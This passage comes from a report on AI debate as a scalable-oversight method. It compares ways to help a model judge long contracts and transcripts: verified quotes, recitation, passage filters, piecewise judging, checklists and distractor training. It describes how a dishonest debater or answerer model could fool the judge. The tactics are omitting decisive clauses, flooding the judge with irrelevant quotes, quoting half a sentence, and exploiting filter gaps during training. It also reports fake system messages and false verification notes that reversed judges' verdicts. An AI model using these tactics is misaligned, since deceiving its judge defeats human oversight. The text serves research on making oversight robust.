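Developers can also help a judge without designing a new protocol. They can check the debaters' quotes automatically, shorten what the judge reads, divide the reading into pieces, or train the judge to ignore distractors. They can combine any of these with word limits, single critiques and mixed panels. Researchers have tested quote checking and some kinds of training on judges, but most of the evidence for shortening the input comes from question-answering models.

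### Quotes that software can check

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the judge could not read the story, so a debater with the wrong answer could have invented a plot in which that answer was right. To guard against this, software labelled quotes that exactly matched the story as verified and all others as unverified, and the judge was instructed to trust only verified quotes.

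Khan and colleagues then measured how much the quotes mattered. GPT-4-Turbo argued and judged in three versions of debate and consultancy: arguments without quotes, quotes without arguments, and both together. In both protocols, the judge was most accurate with quotes alone, clearly less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. The main experiments still used both because people find transcripts with arguments more natural to read.

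The debaters' own prose therefore hurt this judge more than it helped, at least on questions that a passage in a story can settle. The researchers attribute this to prose making it easier for the wrong side to lie. Removing the arguments may also shorten the transcript, so the test doesn't separate the effect of misleading content from the effect of length.

In the contract dispute, quotes from clauses 14 and 41 might be enough. But a critic who finds a wrong step in a proof has to explain the error, not just quote the step. For fields where quotes aren't enough, Khan and colleagues suggest other evidence that a judge can trust, such as simulators in mathematics and experimental data in physics.

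Searching for exact words takes very little compute, even in a very long document. But a match proves only that the words are there. The quote from clause 14 is genuine, but it misleads a judge who doesn't know about clause 41. The program also labels an honest debater's quote "unverified" if one word is wrong. Judges sometimes believed unverified quotes despite the instruction. The program could prevent this by deleting those quotes before the judge reads the transcript.

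### Reciting the evidence before deciding

Since models can copy out the evidence correctly and still answer wrongly, Du and colleagues propose a remedy in two steps:

1. The model reads the long input and copies out everything relevant to the question.
2. A new prompt gives the model only the question and the copied text, and the model answers from those.

They tried this with Mistral 7B on arithmetic word problems, with essays as filler.

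| Added tokens | Answering directly | Reciting first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| 3,750 | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| 7,500 | 43.4% | 66.7% |
| 15,000 | 41.6% | 69.1% |
| 26,250 | 35.5% | 66.7% |

Reciting first raised accuracy by 31 points at 26,250 tokens. It also raised accuracy by about six points when there was no filler, so the shorter input probably explains most but not all of the 31-point gain.

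Reciting the evidence was easy in this test because it sat in one block at the start and the essays were unrelated to it. The researchers also gave GPT-4o two sets of questions about collections of documents, with inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. On the harder set, reciting first raised its score by 2 to 4 points at every length. On the easier set, it raised the score by 2.6 points at 8,000 tokens and not at all at 128,000. A shorter prompt should help most when the original is longest, so the lack of improvement at 128,000 tokens may mean that GPT-4o had more trouble finding the right passages in inputs that long.

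Small open models did worse on these questions when they recited first, because they failed to retrieve the right evidence. Du and colleagues left those scores out of the paper and say the method depends on accurate retrieval. Reciting first fixes poor reasoning over a long input, but it makes retrieval failures worse because the model can no longer see the text it failed to copy.

A judge would read the contract once with or without this method, so the extra work is writing out the recital and reading a short second prompt. More importantly, the recital should come after the debate, when the judge has read the critic's objection and has reason to look for clause 41. A judge that has seen only the answer "yes" might copy clause 14 and stop there. A program could check the recital against the contract in the same way as the debaters' quotes.

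### Selecting passages before judging

A developer can also have a search engine or another model choose which passages the judge reads. This removes most of the length and many of the distractors, but it can remove the decisive passage too. Short extracts helped every model in Hong and colleagues' test, but the researchers had made sure that the extracts contained everything the models needed, which a real filter can't guarantee.

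Subramanian recommends selecting relevant passages for small judges such as Kev-4B, which lost accuracy on longer source texts, but doesn't test this. Whether it would help depends on how often the selected passages include the one needed to decide correctly.

Suppose a judge is 95% accurate on a short excerpt that contains the decisive passage, 50% accurate on an excerpt that lacks it, and 75% accurate on the full text. If the filter keeps the passage with probability p, the judge's accuracy on excerpts is

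0.95p + 0.50(1 − p)

This is better than 75% once p is above 0.25/0.45, or about 56%. In general, selection pays when

p > (F − M) / (K − M)

where K is the accuracy when the filter keeps the passage, M is the accuracy when the passage is missing, and F is the accuracy on the full text.

A missing passage can push the judge's accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. An excerpt that includes clause 14 but omits clause 41 gives the judge a good reason to accept the false "yes". If the judge is right only 10% of the time on such excerpts, the threshold rises to 0.65/0.85, or about 76%.

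| Accuracy on the full text | Threshold if a missing passage leaves 50% | Threshold if it leaves 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22% | 59% |
| 75% | 56% | 76% |
| 92.5% | 94% | 97% |

Kev-4B scored 59% at 8,000 tokens, which is close to the top row, so even a mediocre filter might help it. The bottom row uses GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy in Khan and colleagues' experiments when it could read the whole story. A filter has to be nearly perfect to help a judge that does this well with the full text.

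The threshold is also harder to reach when the verdict depends on several passages. If a filter keeps each of six clauses 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it keeps all six only 53% of the time.

The value of p may change during training. If the filter tends to drop clauses in an appendix, an answerer can earn rewards for mistakes that only the appendix would expose. A filter that kept the decisive passage 90% of the time at the start could then do much worse on the answers that training produces. Developers would need to keep measuring p throughout training.

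Language models have not been reliable at cleaning up their own context. Lee and colleagues tested three methods in which a model improves its prompt or keeps useful information in a separate memory, and none made a noticeable difference when the input contained distractors. The methods removed only some of the irrelevant material and sometimes discarded information the task needed. Lee and colleagues point out that the model doing the cleaning is also vulnerable to distractors.

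Giving models tools such as search and a calculator improved accuracy on clean inputs but lowered it on inputs with distractors, partly because the models relied on whatever the tools returned. None of these methods was designed specifically to filter a record for a judge, so a simple search for clauses about cancellation might do better.

Developers could limit the damage by passing doubtful cases, with the full text, to a stronger judge. Subramanian tried a similar handover on pairs of short answers, one correct and one incorrect. Jev alone was 81.5% accurate. When Claude Opus 5.5 took over the 60% of pairs on which Jev was least confident, accuracy rose to 92.3%, close to the 94.4% Opus reached on all the pairs.

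This works only if the judge is unsure in the cases it gets wrong. An excerpt that contains clause 14 and nothing against it gives the judge little reason to doubt its answer. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4-Turbo sometimes remained more than 98% confident even when swapping the order of the answers reversed its verdict.

### Who chooses the excerpt?

If a single filter leaves out clause 41, nobody tells the judge. A consultant defending the false "yes" has a reason to leave it out. In debate, the second debater would lose if the clause were left out, so at least one side has a reason to find and quote it. The first debater can add other quotes but cannot remove this one.

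For this reason, Khan and colleagues' human judges made different mistakes in the two protocols. In consultancy, their most common error was failing to get the key quotes out of a consultant with the wrong answer. In debate, the honest side's poor use of evidence misled them most often. Debate therefore made judges rely less on a dishonest model's cooperation and more on an honest model's skill.

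A developer can use a filter and debaters together. Suppose the filter keeps the decisive passage 70% of the time and the honest debater independently finds it 80% of the time. Both miss it in 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%, of cases, so the judge sees it in the other 94%. If the judge is right 95% of the time with the passage and 50% without it, as in the earlier example, it would be right about 92% of the time overall.

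The two won't be fully independent if they are copies of the same model, since they may overlook the same clauses. The debaters should also search the original contract, because they can't correct the filter's mistakes if they see only what it kept.

Letting both sides select quotes has its own drawbacks. Two strong models have to read all 40,000 tokens, and a dishonest debater who can't hide clause 41 may try to distract the judge from it with quotes from a dozen other clauses. A limit on each side's quotes would make this harder. A debater can also quote half a sentence and leave out the exception that follows. The rules could let the opponent extend any quote with the surrounding text, and the same program could check the added text.

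### Judging a debate in pieces

A judge can also read the whole record one piece at a time. In *Debatrix* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024), the judge analyses a debate speech by speech, reading each new speech along with its own notes on all the earlier ones. After the last speech, it combines the notes into an analysis of the whole debate and names a winner. Debatrix also repeats the process for separate criteria, such as argument, sources and language, and merges the results.

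The tests used 100 debates from DebateArt, a website where people debate in writing and other users vote on the winner. The debates averaged about 4,300 tokens, and 51 of them had at least 4,000. The tests also used transcripts of 22 four-team debates from university championships, each with eight speeches and about 15,000 tokens. These are much longer than the transcripts in most experiments with AI debaters.

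For DebateArt, a win for the side in favour counted as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win for the side against as 1. The error in the table is the root mean square difference between the judge's verdicts and the voters', multiplied by 100, so lower is better. For the championships, a verdict counted as correct if it named any winning team.

| Judge | Error on DebateArt | Correct on championships |
|---|---|---|
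| ChatGPT, whole debate at once | 51.2 | 0% |
| GPT-4, whole debate at once | 46.6 | 35% |
| ChatGPT, speech by speech | 48.7 | 30% |
| ChatGPT, separate criteria | 45.0 | 12% |
| ChatGPT, both (Debatrix) | 41.8 | 52% |

Debatrix did best on both DebateArt and the championship debates, although it used the weaker model. On DebateArt, judging each criterion separately helped more than reading speech by speech. Reading speech by speech helped more in the championships, mainly because ChatGPT could take in only about 16,000 tokens. It completed only 14% of its verdicts when it had to read the whole debate at once.

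With only 22 championship debates, Debatrix's 52% is not clearly better than chance. Sixteen of the debates had two winning teams and six had one, so a judge that picked a team at random would be right 43% of the time. The DebateArt error is also hard to interpret, because a judge that called every debate a tie would score 48.2, and so would one that never called a tie and was right in about 77% of the debates that had a winner.

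GPT-4's poor result in the championships came from a strong position bias. In 66 verdicts, three for each debate, it never chose either of the two teams that spoke in the first half. In 56 of the 66, it chose the team that spoke last, although that team won only six of the 22 debates. Liang and colleagues suspect that the last speaker seemed more convincing because nobody could reply. Debatrix spread its verdicts much more evenly over the four teams, so reading a debate in pieces may reduce this bias.

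The notes also seem to help. When judging only the quality of argument on DebateArt, ChatGPT had an error of 50.9 if it reread the earlier speeches in full and 47.5 if it read its notes on them. But the final verdict relies on the notes alone, so if the judge's notes on the first objection leave out clause 41, the judge can't recover it later. The design allows the judge to look up relevant parts of earlier speeches, but the researchers did not test this option.

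Rereading the notes with each speech increases the number of tokens the judge reads. In a championship debate, it reads about 1.75 times as many as in a single pass, and about seven times as many with four separate criteria. For debate as scalable oversight, the larger limitation is that Liang and colleagues measured agreement with voters, who may reward the better debater even when the other side is right.

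A judge can also check a long source document in pieces, but each piece adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a developer cuts the 40,000-token contract into 50 pieces and asks the judge whether each one rules out free cancellation in the first year. The judge rejects the answer "yes" if it flags any piece, so a single false alarm about a harmless piece can make it reject a correct answer.

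If no clause stands in the way and the judge raises a false alarm on 1% of pieces, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

This assumes that the mistakes are independent. To lower the figure to 5%, the judge would have to raise false alarms on no more than about 0.1% of pieces. Requiring alarms from two pieces would instead lower it to about 9%, but clause 41 would no longer be enough by itself to reject the false "yes".

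A better rule would have the judge read any flagged pieces together with clause 14 before deciding. At a 1% false-alarm rate, this adds an average of half a harmless piece, or 400 tokens, to the judge's reading. The rule still fails if no single piece looks like a problem, for example when a definition on page 2 changes the meaning of a clause on page 50.

A more recent method divides the verdict into smaller questions and leaves the text whole. Subramanian had judges complete a checklist for each answer separately. Each checklist had six general questions, such as whether the answer follows the instructions, and three to six that another model wrote for the task. On a test of following instructions, Kev-4B's accuracy rose from 72% to 81%. On the pairs of correct and incorrect answers, it rose by less than two points, which could easily be chance. The five strongest fast judges gained almost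 nothing from checklists.

Checklists also made Jev harder to manipulate. A note claiming that someone had verified the wrong answer reversed 23% of its correct verdicts without a checklist and 5% with one. But checklists made another judge, DReX-Max, easier to fool with a fake system message, which reversed 5% of its correct verdicts without a checklist and 22% with one. All these answers were short, so the tests don't show whether a checklist helps a judge find a decisive clause in a long contract.

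### Training against distractors

The measures so far change what the judge reads, but Lee and colleagues tried to make the model itself better at ignoring distractors. They trained three open models on questions with the same kinds of distractors as NoisyBench. One method trained the models to imitate example answers, and another rewarded them for each correct answer.

A model rewarded only for its answer can be right from memory or by luck, without using the evidence. The researchers therefore added a second reward, RARE (rationale-aware reward). The model had to copy or paraphrase the helpful information from its input between special tags, and another model checked the tagged text against a reference text. The table gives average scores on NoisyBench with hard distractors.

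| Model | Untrained | Imitation | Reward for answers | Reward for answers and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Rewarding evidence added about two points for each model. In the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from the reward for correct answers. Imitation made both Qwen models worse, which the researchers attribute to the models forgetting skills they already had. Simply telling the Qwen models how to find and use the relevant text made little difference.

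Some of the gain probably comes from the model improving in general. On a set of hard science questions, the trained 8B model scored 38% with hard distractors, while the untrained model scored 30% without distractors. The averages are harmonic means, which exaggerate changes in the lowest scores. For Qwen3-4B, the ordinary average rose from 34% to 43% with both rewards.

Lee and colleagues did not test the trained models as judges. The case for rewarding evidence may be stronger for judges, because a judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time and earns half the rewards. Tang and colleagues' training used judging tasks and made small judges much more accurate on long source texts, partly by improving their formatting.

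Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to judge debates, using 569 examples from debates between people. The model became more accurate when trained to give only the correct verdict, but less accurate when trained to imitate the human judges' reasoning. This result and those for the Qwen models suggest that examples of good reasoning are a poor way to train a judge, although the experiments differ in many other respects.

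Training a judge in these ways requires debates with known answers. A reward for evidence also requires someone to mark the decisive passage in each debate, which is easier for a contract than for a disputed research result. The distractors in training have to resemble those the judge will face. If the debaters are trained afterwards, they may find new ways to distract the judge, and developers would have to collect examples of them and retrain the judge.

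| Measure | Failure it addresses | Evidence in judging tasks | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified quotes | Invented evidence | Judges did better with quotes than with arguments alone (Khan and colleagues) | Genuine quotes can mislead, and nobody may quote the key passage |
| Recitation | Poor reasoning over long inputs | None from Du and colleagues, who tested problem-solving and question answering | The judge may copy the wrong passages |
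| Passage selection | Length and distractors | Subramanian recommends it without a test | The filter may drop the decisive passage |
| Judging in pieces | Transcripts that are too long, and position bias | Closer agreement with voters (Liang and colleagues) | Links between pieces get lost, and false alarms add up |
| Checklists | Weak overall judgement | Gains for weaker judges on short answers (Subramanian) | Little gain for strong judges |
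| Training | Distractors | Large gains for small judges on long texts (Tang and colleagues) | New distractors, and the need for known answers |
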